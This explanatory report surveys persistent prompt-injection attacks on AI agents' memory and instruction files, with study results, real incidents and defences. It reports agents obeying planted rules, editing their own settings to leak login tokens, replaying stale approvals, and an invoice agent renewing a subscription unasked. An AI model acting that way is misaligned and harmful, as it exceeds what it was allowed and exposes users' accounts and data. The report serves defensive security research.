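Gadgil and colleagues skipped the entry stage by putting the malicious text directly into the files of a made-up user's workspace. They then gave the agent an ordinary task and repeated each test ten times.

Xie and colleagues gave the agent the malicious text as a request. They then ended the session, discarded the conversation and kept only what the agent had stored. Their 486 cases covered shopping, travel and finance.

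| Study | Where the text began | Models | Success in later sessions | Comparison without the attack or without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zombie Agents* | Web page | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | About 77% of later tasks, with unedited history | None given |
| Das and colleagues | Email | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80–100%, depending on the memory | 5% without memory |
| Das and colleagues | Email | GPT-5-mini | 15–85%, depending on the memory | 0% without memory |
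| *MemHarmBench* | Outside content, with a task to adopt it | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.5–62.5% of all attempts | 2.5% in a separate test with a harmless image |
| Gadgil and colleagues | Already in the agent's files | Two Claude and two GPT models | 0–100%, depending on the model and goal | None given |
| Xie and colleagues | Request to the agent | Five models, including GPT-5-mini | 41.9% on average | None given |

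The attacks can't be ranked by these rates, because the studies start counting at different stages. *MemHarmBench*, for example, reports success rates of 59 to 76 per cent for rules from outside content, but only when the agent had saved the rule. The table gives the share of all attempts, calculated from the study's counts.

Das and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that memory causes the problem, because they ran the same attack with and without memory. The attack succeeded 5 per cent of the time without memory, possibly because the assistant found the malicious email in the inbox again.

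Das and colleagues' higher figures apply to an attacker who can test emails on a copy of the assistant beforehand. An automated process improved each email over up to 40 rounds against the copy, and the researchers then tested the best version on new cases. When they tried emails developed for GPT-5-mini unchanged on GPT-5, the success rate fell from 85 to 0 per cent with one kind of memory, but only from 80 to 70 per cent with another.

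### Why two studies seem to disagree

*Zombie Agents* concludes that shortening or summarising an agent's memory does not reliably remove a planted instruction. Gadgil and colleagues found that outside text rarely made an agent overwrite its trusted files, but that malicious text already in those files could persist. The studies agree that a stored instruction can last but differ on how easily it gets stored, and most of that difference seems to come from the step where the agent writes to its memory or files.

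The two simplest designs in *Zombie Agents* automatically saved whatever the agent read, so the model did not have to decide whether a web page was worth remembering. One kept a running history of recent activity, and the other stored records in a database for later searches.

By contrast, the agents that Gadgil and colleagues tested had to choose to edit a file containing their own rules. The workspace encouraged these edits by telling the agent to save useful information without asking first. The agents still seemed to treat the files as more privileged than outside text. But this finding is based on early attempts, and the study gives no success rate for them. A more persistent attacker might have done better.

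The memory design determines whether the model chooses what is saved. Das and colleagues compared designs while keeping the model and kind of attack the same. In one, the assistant had to use a tool to add an item to a list. In another, an open-source system called Mem0 automatically extracted facts from each exchange. With GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded 15 per cent of the time with the list and 85 per cent with Mem0. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 85 and 80 per cent. Having to choose what to save may have protected GPT-5-mini, but it didn't protect Gemini. These rates cover the whole attack, so some of the difference could come from stages after saving.

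The choice of model also matters when the model has to decide whether to save the text. In Xie and colleagues' shopping cases, GLM-5.1 saved the malicious text 37 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 97.5 per cent. When a model in their tests didn't save the text, it had usually refused explicitly.

An agent that usually resists planted instructions can still save them if the user's task calls for saving a rule. Claude Code, one of the two products that Gadgil and colleagues had found hard to infect, saved the outside rules in *MemHarmBench* 92 per cent of the time with GPT-5 and 83 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The request to adopt a convention probably explains much of the difference, although the models also differed and *MemHarmBench* used the product's own memory.

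No study varied the write step, the memory design and the model together, so we can't say exactly how much each contributes. The evidence suggests that an agent is most exposed when software saves everything the agent reads, or when its user asks it to learn rules from a document that a stranger could have written.

### How long the instruction lasts

In *Zombie Agents*, newer material pushed ordinary injected instructions out of the agent's running history. The study's own attack stayed in the history throughout the test because it made the agent return to the malicious page and reread the instructions. Blocking the page should therefore break the cycle, though the study doesn't test this.

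Summarising the agent's history reduced the attack's success more than the paper's conclusion suggests. The attack succeeded in about 77 per cent of later tasks when the agent kept its history unedited. The rate fell to about 12 per cent when the agent stored reflections on its experience instead, and to between 3 and 15 per cent when it refined the experience into lessons. At 12 per cent, the agent still obeys the attacker in about one in eight tasks, which is too many for an agent that can run commands.

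Attackers may also be able to adapt their attacks to work despite summarising. Mem0 reduces conversations to short facts, but the attacks that Das and colleagues tuned for it succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time against both models.

The database results in *Zombie Agents* depended on heavy exposure. Agents completed 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead them to the malicious page, leaving about 240 copies of the attacker's text in a database of 3,000 entries. A search that returned 50 entries then included about 23 malicious ones. This shows what can happen when an agent visits a poisoned site repeatedly, but it is weak evidence about a single visit. The paper also describes medical and shopping agents infected by one visit, but gives no success rates for them.

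The email attack needed only one exposure, and its success rate did not decline steadily over 100 sessions, though it did depend on what happened in between. Das and colleagues shuffled the ordinary sessions 20 times for an assistant that relied on its running history. The attack always worked in 14 of the orderings and worked much less often in the other six.

*MemHarmBench* found some decline over a shorter period. Among cases in which Claude Code had saved the rule, the success rate fell after four unrelated sessions from 70 to 60 per cent with GPT-5, and from 62.5 to 50 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a few cases, the agent didn't follow the rule at first but did after the four sessions, so a single test in which the agent doesn't follow the rule doesn't prove that the instruction is gone.

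A planted instruction can survive in a file even if the agent recognises it as malicious. Gadgil and colleagues planted a rule that told the agent to add code that prints the user's private key. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every time, but the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten three-session tests. With another planted rule, Opus warned the user and offered to delete the text, but usually left it in place. Leaving the text respects the user's control of the file, but a less careful model may read it next. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed the private-key rule in eight of ten single-session tests.

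GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 usually deleted the private-key rule and wrote a safety rule in its place. But GPT-5.2 copied another planted instruction, which required an outdated software package with known security flaws, into AGENTS.md. Codex loads that file automatically, so the instruction became more prominent. GPT-5.2 didn't install the package, so a security team that counted only harmful actions would have recorded this as a failed attack.

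### Whether the agent reads and obeys it

A stored instruction has no effect until it reaches the model. Xie and colleagues found that stored instructions always reached the model when the system loaded the storage automatically. When the agent had to search the storage, they reached it only about half the time, mostly because the agent didn't run a search.

Once the model had the instruction, success depended on what the attacker wanted to change. In the same study, attacks meant to change a fact succeeded from start to finish 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 35.5 per cent for those meant to change an action and 6.8 per cent for those meant to change a preference. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model readily uses a stored fact as background, but a planted preference has to override the model's existing criteria for making a choice.

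Gadgil and colleagues found large differences between models in how often they obeyed instructions already in their files:

| Model | Add code that prints a private key | Install a package with known flaws | Recommend a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each result comes from only ten runs, so a difference of 10 percentage points is a single run. Each instruction was also in a different file, so differences between the columns may be due to the file as well as the goal. The study doesn't report how often the models would have recommended the card without the planted rule.

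Even so, the stronger model in each family refused to expose a key but usually installed the flawed package. Copying a private key into program code looks like theft, while installing a particular version of a package is a normal part of software work. The credit-card rule could also pass for a user's preference, and it would benefit a company as well as a criminal.

An instruction can spread to a new place when an agent obeys it. In the three-session tests, Haiku added the key-printing code in six of ten first sessions and in all ten final sessions. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the agent finding code from the first session already in the program and becoming less suspicious of it. Deleting the rule from CLAUDE.md would not have removed that code.

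Users may not notice that anything is wrong. In *MemHarmBench*, agents that had saved a rule from outside content followed it, completed the user's task and showed no unusual behaviour in 55.7 per cent of cases. A user who checked only that the expense summary was complete would have accepted the wrong payee. To notice the error, they would have had to compare the summary with the original record.

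### Working out the chance of success

For one attempt and one later session, the chance that a planted instruction works is the product of three rates:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(read again, if saved) × P(obeyed, if read)

Xie and colleagues measured all three. Their results for a shopping assistant show how two models can have similar overall rates for different reasons.

| | GLM-5.1 | Llama 3.1 8B |
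|---|---|---|
| Saved | 37.0% | 96.3% |
| Read again, if saved | 93.3% | 74.4% |
| Obeyed, if read | 100% | 39.6% |
| Overall | 34.5% | 28.4% |

In 1,000 attempts on each assistant, GLM would save the planted instruction 370 times, read it again in 345 of those cases, and obey it every time it did. Llama would save it 963 times, read it again in 716 of those cases, and obey it in 284. GLM was much less likely to save the instruction, but much more likely to obey it after reading it again.

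These rates apply to malicious text that arrives as a request. No one has measured how often a stranger's text gets into an agent's trusted files, so any estimate has to assume a rate. If the agent saved such text 5 per cent of the time and GLM's other two rates stayed the same, the overall chance would be 0.05 × 0.933 × 1, or about 4.7 per cent. The other two rates could well differ, since an agent may give more weight to its instruction files than to its other records.

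The calculation covers one later session, and each further session gives a saved instruction another chance to work. Some users never raise the subject that would make the agent retrieve it. But if the instruction stays in storage for months, the chance that it works at least once could approach the chance that the agent saved it, which makes the write step especially worth protecting.

### Defences and their cost

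Defences that look for suspicious text did poorly in these studies. Xie and colleagues tested four programs designed to detect prompt injection or unsafe content. The programs caught 0 to 14.8 per cent of the attacks when the text first arrived, and 0.4 to 36.2 per cent when it reappeared in a later session. These low rates are understandable, because a sentence naming a company's preferred payee can look harmless without the records that contradict it. The study doesn't report how often the programs flagged harmless text, so we don't know how much they would inconvenience users.

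*Zombie Agents* tested three ways of wording the agent's prompt that were meant to make it ignore instructions in outside material. These wordings reduced the attack's success rate by about 10 to 15 percentage points, but it stayed above 60 per cent. The paper doesn't report whether they made the agent less useful.

Das and colleagues had better results with rules that the software enforces. They also measured how well the assistant still performed seven kinds of ordinary task, such as recalling a fact or replying to an email. The table gives their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a searchable record of past conversations.

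| Defence | Attack success | Average success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Save only what the user writes | 5% | 89% |
| Save nothing more once the assistant has read outside material in a session | 5% | 71% |
| Limit each saved item to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
| Block sending in any session that has used outside material, including saved material | 0% | 71% |

The averages don't show which tasks stopped working. Saving only the user's words cut the assistant's success at recalling its own earlier suggestions from 95 to 25 per cent. Each of the two defences that scored 71 per cent made two of the seven kinds of task impossible. One stopped the assistant from remembering anything it learned while handling email. The other stopped it from replying to an email it had just read unless a person stepped in, which makes an email assistant much less useful.

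The length limit was the least dependable defence, because an attacker can write a shorter instruction. When Gemini kept its memories in a list, the limit didn't reduce the attack's success, but Gemini's success on ordinary tasks fell from 74 to 59 per cent.

Blocking outgoing messages was the only defence that stopped the attack with every kind of memory and both models. Das and colleagues also prove that it must work, but the proof holds only if the system labels every saved item that could have come from an outsider. An organisation adding this defence to an existing assistant would have to decide how to treat memories saved before labelling began. Trusting them all would allow an instruction planted earlier to work, but distrusting them all would stop the assistant from sending messages whenever it used an old memory.

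## Has this been used against real people?

People have tried to hijack real users' AI agents, and at least one agent on a customer's computer began to obey a planted instruction. Confirmed cases of attackers stealing data or money this way are much harder to find.

Most of the attacks described so far, including AgentForger, are demonstrations by researchers. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. A demonstration shows that an attack can work on the product tested, but not that anyone has used it on a stranger. Attempts found outside a laboratory are better evidence of a threat to ordinary users. Criminals' sales of attack tools show that there is interest in them, but not that they work.

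### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

Microsoft published a study of real attempts in February 2026. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed links in email traffic that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. They found more than 50 distinct prompts (exactly 50, according to the body of the study) designed to add a recommendation to the assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. Some press reports mistakenly give the number of companies as 50.

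The links typically sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website, though some arrived by email. Clicking the button opens the reader's own assistant and gives it a prompt containing the expected request for a summary, plus an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the reader asks which supplier to use. Like AgentForger, the method combines parameter-to-prompt injection with a persistence channel, but it is used to get the company recommended rather than to gain access to the account.

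Every case involved a real business, including one security vendor. Website plugins and ready-made code for these buttons are freely available, and their makers promote them as a way to get AI assistants to cite a site. Some website owners may have seen the buttons as ordinary marketing. But visitors to their sites hadn't agreed to the hidden instruction, and several prompts promoted health or financial sites, where biased advice could do real harm.

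The study is strong evidence that companies are attempting this, but it may well understate the scale, because it counts distinct prompts and one prompt can reach thousands of readers. It would also have missed any button whose link nobody had emailed.

Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether anyone received a different recommendation as a result. Its only example of a saved memory uses a fictional website, and its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. Microsoft also notes that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot.

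The experiments by Xie and colleagues give another reason for doubt. Planted preferences worked far less often than planted facts, and a request to trust a company looks more like a preference. But the most aggressive prompts Microsoft found contained whole product descriptions, which a model might treat as facts.

### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

A case from October 2026 provides better evidence that an attack reached an agent. Forever Security, a firm that sells monitoring for AI agents, found an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install function-color, a malicious JavaScript package from the public library npm. The customer's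 coding agent tried to install the package, but Forever's software blocked it.

Nobody knew how the file had got there. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever assumes a browser picked it up from a compromised website. This is plausible because a website can save a file to Downloads without a click. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but they don't apply that check to plain text. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that journalists at Bleeping Computer confirmed the download step with a harmless file, but none of this shows that the customer's file arrived that way.

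Forever then ran its own tests, which need to be kept apart from what it found.

| | Customer's computer | Codex tests | Claude Code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Written by an unknown attacker | The attacker's file, mostly with a harmless program in place of the package | A new file written by Forever |
| What the agent did | Tried to install the package | Changed its own settings and ran the planted program | Changed its settings to send requests to the researchers' server |
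| How often | One known case | More than 90% of attempts | About half of attempts |
| Result | Forever's software blocked the installation | The planted program ran | The server received the user's login token |

Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. In the tests, Codex acted on the file before starting its assigned task. The settings it changed apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the attacker's command. Forever ran the real malicious package only once, on an isolated virtual machine.

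Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to design a different attack. Once it had accepted the settings change, each request it sent carried the user's login token to the researchers' server. They presented a captured token to Anthropic's service, which treated them as the user. They had taken over the account without the agent running any of their code. In about a fifth of tests, they could also run code on the computer within the same session.

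Press accounts differ on these results. TechRadar reports that the customer's file contained instructions to steal session tokens as well as install malware, but in Help Net Security's more detailed account, only Forever's own file targeted a token. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that Claude Code processed remote code 50 per cent of the time, whereas Help Net Security gives that figure for the settings change. The settings change alone exposes the account, but an attacker who can run code may also control the computer.

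Forever reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes. Clubic reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. Customers of an agent-security firm probably use agents more than most people do, so these figures are a poor guide to other people's habits.

The find was one incident on one computer, reported by the firm whose product stopped it. But it goes further than Microsoft's study because an agent acted on the attacker's instruction outside a test.

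### Injections on the public web

An attacker can also leave instructions on a web page for any agent that reads it. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for such text in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. The researchers searched for known phrases, used Google's Gemini model to classify the matches, and checked the results by hand.

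Most of the injections Google found were pranks, self-promotion, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number tried to steal data, and others tried to delete files, but these were crude. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many injections it contained, so it's unclear how many more there were.

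*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports 15,387 confirmed injections. Its authors, mostly academics with no agent-security product to sell, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in part of the October 2025 archive and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. Some injections had more than one purpose, so the rows below overlap.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
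| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Replace the agent's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Thirteen of the injections, fewer than one in a thousand, were attempts to steal data. Nine targeted only the hidden instructions that the model's developer had given it, and the other four targeted secrets. The researchers classed another 157 as attempts to make an agent run harmful commands, such as deleting files.

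Both studies suggest that data theft through public web pages was rare at the time. They can't show how common it is elsewhere, because Common Crawl doesn't contain private mailboxes, shared company documents or most social media. Both also began by searching for known phrases, so they would have missed instructions with unusual wording.

Email is probably a more attractive route, since an attacker can choose the recipient. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. So attackers are trying this outside research, although finding such emails doesn't show that an assistant obeyed them.

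### Tools for sale

Criminals are also preparing for such attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that write hidden instructions into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month. One tool produced an invitation with instructions for the recipient's agent to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions. The invitation appeared in the calendar before the recipient accepted it. Zenity Labs had used a calendar invitation against Perplexity's Comet browser, so sellers may be adapting published research.

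An advertisement doesn't show that the tool works or that anyone has bought it. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process the instruction in one of the sample PDFs. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) brought the subject wider attention in August, but it relies on Proofpoint's research, so it isn't separate evidence.

Proofpoint mentions one real use of prompt injection by scammers. Unit 42, a threat research team, found a scam page with hidden text meant to get the page approved by an AI system that reviews advertisements. The attack targeted that system, not an agent working in someone's account.

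Other criminals have put malicious tools where people who use AI agents might install them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the antivirus company ESET identified thousands of malicious AI tools, and tens of thousands of suspicious ones, in the first half of 2026. These are counts of tools available to download, so they don't measure how many people have been harmed.

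### Thefts that didn't need a hijacked agent

Criminals already steal access to AI accounts in more familiar ways. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* describes codexui-android, an npm package that gave Codex users a web interface. It worked as promised for about a month, then an update began sending users' Codex tokens to the attacker's server. These included a refresh token, which doesn't expire, according to Aikido Security, the firm that found the theft. The package had more than 29,000 downloads a week, but that count can include automated systems and repeat installations, so the number of victims is unknown.

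Tokens for AI services also turn up among stolen credentials. According to the company blog Engenious, the identity security firm Okta analysed data taken from 5,871 infected computers that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. Of 44,791 tokens in a common format, 555 (about 1.2 per cent) belonged to AI services. These thefts can lead to account takeover, but the malware took the tokens directly, without tricking a model.

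Malware can also persist through an agent's settings. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes Miasma, a self-copying program from June 2026 that can add commands to the settings of 13 coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The commands collect credentials, which Miasma uses to copy itself into more projects. Some of the commands run automatically when the agent starts, so training the model to resist prompt injection wouldn't stop them.

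One real theft may have begun with a hijacked agent, but this is unproven. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that on 17 February someone used a stolen publishing token to release an altered version of Cline, a coding assistant. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw without asking for it. The altered version was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. A researcher at Endor Labs rated the impact as low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its gateway.

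Before the incident, security researcher Adnan Khan had found a way to steal such tokens from Cline by prompt injection. Cline used Claude to sort problem reports from the public and gave it enough access to run commands, so an outsider could put an instruction for Claude in the title of a report. If the thief used this method, they stole a real credential by hijacking an agent. But it wasn't clear who the thief was, and The Hacker News doesn't establish how they obtained the token.

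### Why so few cases are known

Nobody appears to have confirmed real attacks through the OpenClaw link flaw. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) reported "no confirmed widespread exploitation" on 4 February, which doesn't rule out isolated attacks or later ones. More generally, no new case with an identified victim seems to have become public in November or December 2026.

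Attacks may be rare because criminals don't need them. Proofpoint suggests they have little reason to change methods while tricking people still works so well. Google adds that attackers used to consider prompt injection difficult, and that the AI systems they compromised often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. It expects both obstacles to shrink as agents become more capable.

Attacks may also be underreported, because a hijacked agent searches files, reads mail and sends messages from the user's account, just as it does when working normally. A log may show that the agent sent a report to an outside address without showing whether the user wanted it to. In the Downloads case, the agent tried to install a package that the security firm already knew to be malicious. If the file had contained an instruction to email a document instead, there might have been no alarm. A victim who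 finds that confidential information has leaked may not think to check the agent's activity from weeks earlier.

The sources' commercial interests also make the evidence harder to judge. Forever, Proofpoint, Barracuda and ESET all sell security products, as does Zenity, which produced many of the demonstrations described earlier. These firms gain customers when a threat looks urgent, but they also have access to customers' mail and computers, where attacks are most likely to appear. Forever's researchers conclude that defenders should watch the agent as well as the user, which is the service Forever sells, but they also recommend free precautions.

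AI companies have the opposite incentive, since customers may hesitate to connect their accounts to a product with a history of hijackings. Google and Microsoft sell both assistants and security services, so it is hard to tell which incentive is stronger for them.

Proofpoint's researchers acknowledge that most reporting on prompt injection attacks through email comes from research and speculation instead of real incidents. This deserves more weight because Proofpoint sells a product that detects such attacks, and so would have good reason to publicise successful ones. That makes a hidden wave of successful attacks on ordinary mailboxes somewhat less likely, but it doesn't rule out targeted attacks on a few valuable victims.

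The number of people at risk is also uncertain. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes a 2026 report by Menlo, probably the investment firm Menlo Ventures. According to the report, 36 per cent of consumers have given agents access to their email, 33 per cent to their web browsers, 29 per cent to cloud storage and 20 per cent to financial accounts. TechRadar doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all consumers or only of those who use agents, which could change the totals greatly. Menlo Ventures invests in AI companies, so if it published the report, it benefits from an impression of rapid adoption. The figures don't show whether an agent with access to email can send it as well as read it.

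## How can the makers of agents prevent it?

Makers can most easily stop a tampered link at the page it opens, before any model reads the link's instruction. They also need defences at later stages, because such instructions can arrive in emails, documents and installed tools.

### The page that receives the link

The simplest defence is for the page to fill in the chat box and wait for the user to press "send", which adds one keypress for an honest user. Removing the feature altogether, as OpenAI reportedly did after AgentForger, is safer, but it stops other software from opening the assistant with a question already filled in.

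Waiting for the user to press "send" helps only if users can tell what they are sending. The "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found combined a request for the summary a visitor wanted with an instruction to remember a company, and many visitors would presumably have pressed "send". The page should therefore state that the text came from a link and display all of it, including any part that would normally be hidden below the edge of the box. It should also check that a person pressed the button, because a hijacked browser agent could open a tampered link and submit the prompt itself.

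Some people will still send a prompt they haven't read. To limit the harm, a maker could switch off connectors and memory in every conversation opened from a link until the user turns them on. People who use such links to ask about their own files would then have to do this each time.

OWASP's guidance supports this caution about text that seems to come from the user. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the organisation's list of the main risks of agents, which begins with "agent goal hijack". According to LatticeFlow AI, a company that turns such lists into tests, one control for this risk is to treat all natural-language input as untrusted, including what the user provides. An assistant has to obey its user, but in parameter-to-prompt injection the attacker's text arrives as the user's message, so a system that trusts every such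 message has no defence against the attack.

### When the agent opens a link

An agent that browses the web opens links itself, which attackers can exploit to steal data. In the attacks on Copilot and Rovo, for example, the assistant opened an address it had built from private data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a safeguard against this.

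OpenAI considered letting agents open only links to well-known sites but found two problems. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted site and end on the attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings about harmless pages, which can teach people to click through without thinking.

Before its agent opens a link automatically, ChatGPT checks whether the exact address is already public, because an address published before the conversation is unlikely to contain a secret from it. OpenAI keeps an index of web addresses, collected by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, the agent can open it. If it isn't, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may share information from the conversation.

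This check would probably have blocked the thefts from Copilot and Rovo. The drawback is that users occasionally see a warning about pages that are new or that exist only for them, such as a personal booking page. OpenAI doesn't report how often users see these warnings or how many leaks the check has stopped.

This safeguard protects an agent that follows links, but not a user who clicks one. In AgentForger, the employee's browser opened an address on the real ChatGPT site, and the stolen data was later sent out by email. OpenAI says that the check covers only data leaking through the address itself, and that a page the agent opens may still contain harmful instructions.

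OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) calls the mechanism Safe Url and says it covers searches in ChatGPT's research tool and pages opened in the Atlas browser. Safe Url would not have stopped Atlas from messaging a user's WhatsApp contacts in Zenity's test, because the agent sent those messages through a site where the user was signed in.

### Settings that a prompt can't change

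AgentForger worked partly because text in a conversation could change an agent's approval settings, schedules and published status. A maker can prevent this by letting the model only propose such changes, and having ordinary software apply them only after the user confirms them on a separate screen that the model can't operate.

The screen has to describe the effect of the change. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies published two months after the AgentForger fix, advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. An employee who might agree at once to "Connect Outlook" would probably hesitate at a notice that a new agent will run every five minutes and send email to any address without asking.

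Confirmation adds about a minute to building an agent, which people rarely do. Users can still create legitimate unattended agents by choosing "Never ask". But confirmation won't prevent a mistake by someone who confirms everything.

It also fails if there is another way to change the settings. OpenClaw's approval rules had a proper control page, but anyone with the gateway's token could change them directly. In the tests that followed the Downloads folder case, Codex and Claude Code edited their own settings files. Makers of coding agents therefore have to keep those files outside the folders where the agent can write, or have the software ignore any change the user hasn't confirmed.

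Updates can change what an agent can do without anyone changing its settings. A connector that could only read data when the user approved it may later gain the ability to write. OpenAI recommends keeping such new actions off until the responsible person has reviewed them. ChatGPT administrators can either do this or enable new actions automatically, according to OpenAI's overview of workspace agents. Enabling them automatically saves work, but it also extends earlier approvals to actions that nobody considered at the time.

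Companies can also limit who builds agents and who publishes them to colleagues. In ChatGPT, the publishing permission covers the company's shared directory, so withholding it would probably not have stopped AgentForger, which needed only a private agent in one employee's account.

### Narrower access for each agent

Restricting an agent's tools may give less protection than it seems to. Auth0, which sells login software, gives the example of a finance executive who asks an agent to check the day's meetings. The agent may have only a calendar tool, but if that tool holds a token for the executive's whole Google account, anyone who steals the token can also get into the executive's mail and files.

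Makers of agents can prevent this by issuing narrower tokens. In OpenAI's recommended design, each request creates a task with its own token, tied to the user and to the software running the agent. The agent's software exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works for one service and one kind of action. The service then independently checks whether the action is allowed. The credentials stay out of the text the model reads, so a prompt injection can't make the model output them.

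Security vendor Akto's summary, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, gives similar advice under "identity and privilege abuse". It recommends short-lived credentials for narrow uses, each limited to a particular resource where possible. Aikido reports that OWASP extends this to autonomy with "least agency", the principle that an agent should get only as much freedom to act as its task needs. For example, an agent that drafts replies doesn't need permission to send them.

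Short-lived tokens work best against theft. If the stolen OpenClaw token had expired after ten minutes, an attacker would have had ten minutes to use it, which can still be long enough to run a program that stays on the computer. Short-lived tokens do much less against an agent that the attacker controls. If the agent runs on a schedule, the platform will keep issuing it a new token for each run unless a person has to renew its permission from time to time.

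Narrow tokens also don't ensure that an agent's actions belong to its task. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to make the legal commitment that comes with renewing, so a separate check has to stop the renewal.

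Limits on a connector have a similar gap. OpenAI explains that a rule in ChatGPT can stop an agent from searching mail for the word "confidential", but the rule doesn't filter results, so another permitted search may still return a message containing that word.

Makers can also give an agent its own identity instead of having it act as its user. Colleagues and anyone reading the logs can then tell the agent's actions from the employee's, and the agent can start with no access. The phishing messages in Zenity's tests were convincing because they came from the employee's real Teams account, so a separate identity would have weakened them.

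Workspace agents can already use either the account of whoever runs them or a shared connection of their own. For the shared connection, OpenAI recommends a service account, which belongs to software rather than to a person. Everyone allowed to use the agent acts through the shared connection, so if the builder connects a personal account, colleagues may be able to read the builder's data or act as the builder. A separate account for the agent helps only if it has less access than the people who use the agent.

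Agents with separate identities can still share a weakness. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) examines Microsoft's system for managing agent identities, in which several agents can be made from one template, called a blueprint. An attacker who controls the blueprint can add a credential to it and then sign in as any agent made from it, even in other companies. Makers who give each agent its own identity therefore also have to protect whatever creates those identities.

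These limits make agents more awkward to use. When a legitimate task needs access that nobody foresaw, the agent has to stop and ask for it. OpenAI warns that too much friction can drive employees to tools with fewer controls.

### Approvals that outlive their purpose

Many agents remember users' answers to permission requests so that they can ask less often. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, show how an attacker can exploit this. In what they call residual authority replay, a user approves an action for a good reason, the agent stores the approval, and a later malicious instruction uses it. The user did give the approval, and the software applies it as designed.

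The attack works backwards from the harm the attacker wants:

1. The attacker works out which actions would normally make the agent ask for approval.
2. They find harmless tasks that would lead a user to approve the same actions, or wait for the user to do so in ordinary work.
3. The agent stores those approvals.
4. The attacker plants an instruction or changes a file, and the agent acts without asking again.

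Zhang and colleagues read the code of eight coding agents and found that four store approvals in a form that can cover later actions. Of these, Goose records only the tool, so approving one command in its command-line tool approves every later one. Gemini CLI records the name of the command, so a user who lets it change the permissions on one note also lets it change the permissions on any file later. Codex records the beginning of the command, and OpenCode records the exact command.

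The researchers then measured how quickly approvals accumulate. They took actions that would have needed approval from a new user and counted how many went through without it after a series of harmless tasks. With Goose, all of them went through after one task. With Gemini CLI, the share was 12 per cent after one task, 44 per cent after two and 84 per cent after 64. Codex and OpenCode reached only 12 and 11 per cent after 64 tasks.

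To see how this affects attacks, the study used 508 cases from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for testing prompt injection. Each case had a history of up to 64 harmless tasks, chosen without checking whether their approvals would help the attacker. The researchers split the chance of success into three parts:

P(success) = P(model tries the action) × P(no approval needed, if tried) × P(attack works, if the action runs)

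For GPT-4.1 after one earlier task, this was 0.393 × 0.173 × 0.780, or about 5 per cent. After 64 tasks it was 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687, or about 28 per cent. The model was only slightly more likely to attempt the harmful action, but by then almost nothing blocked it.

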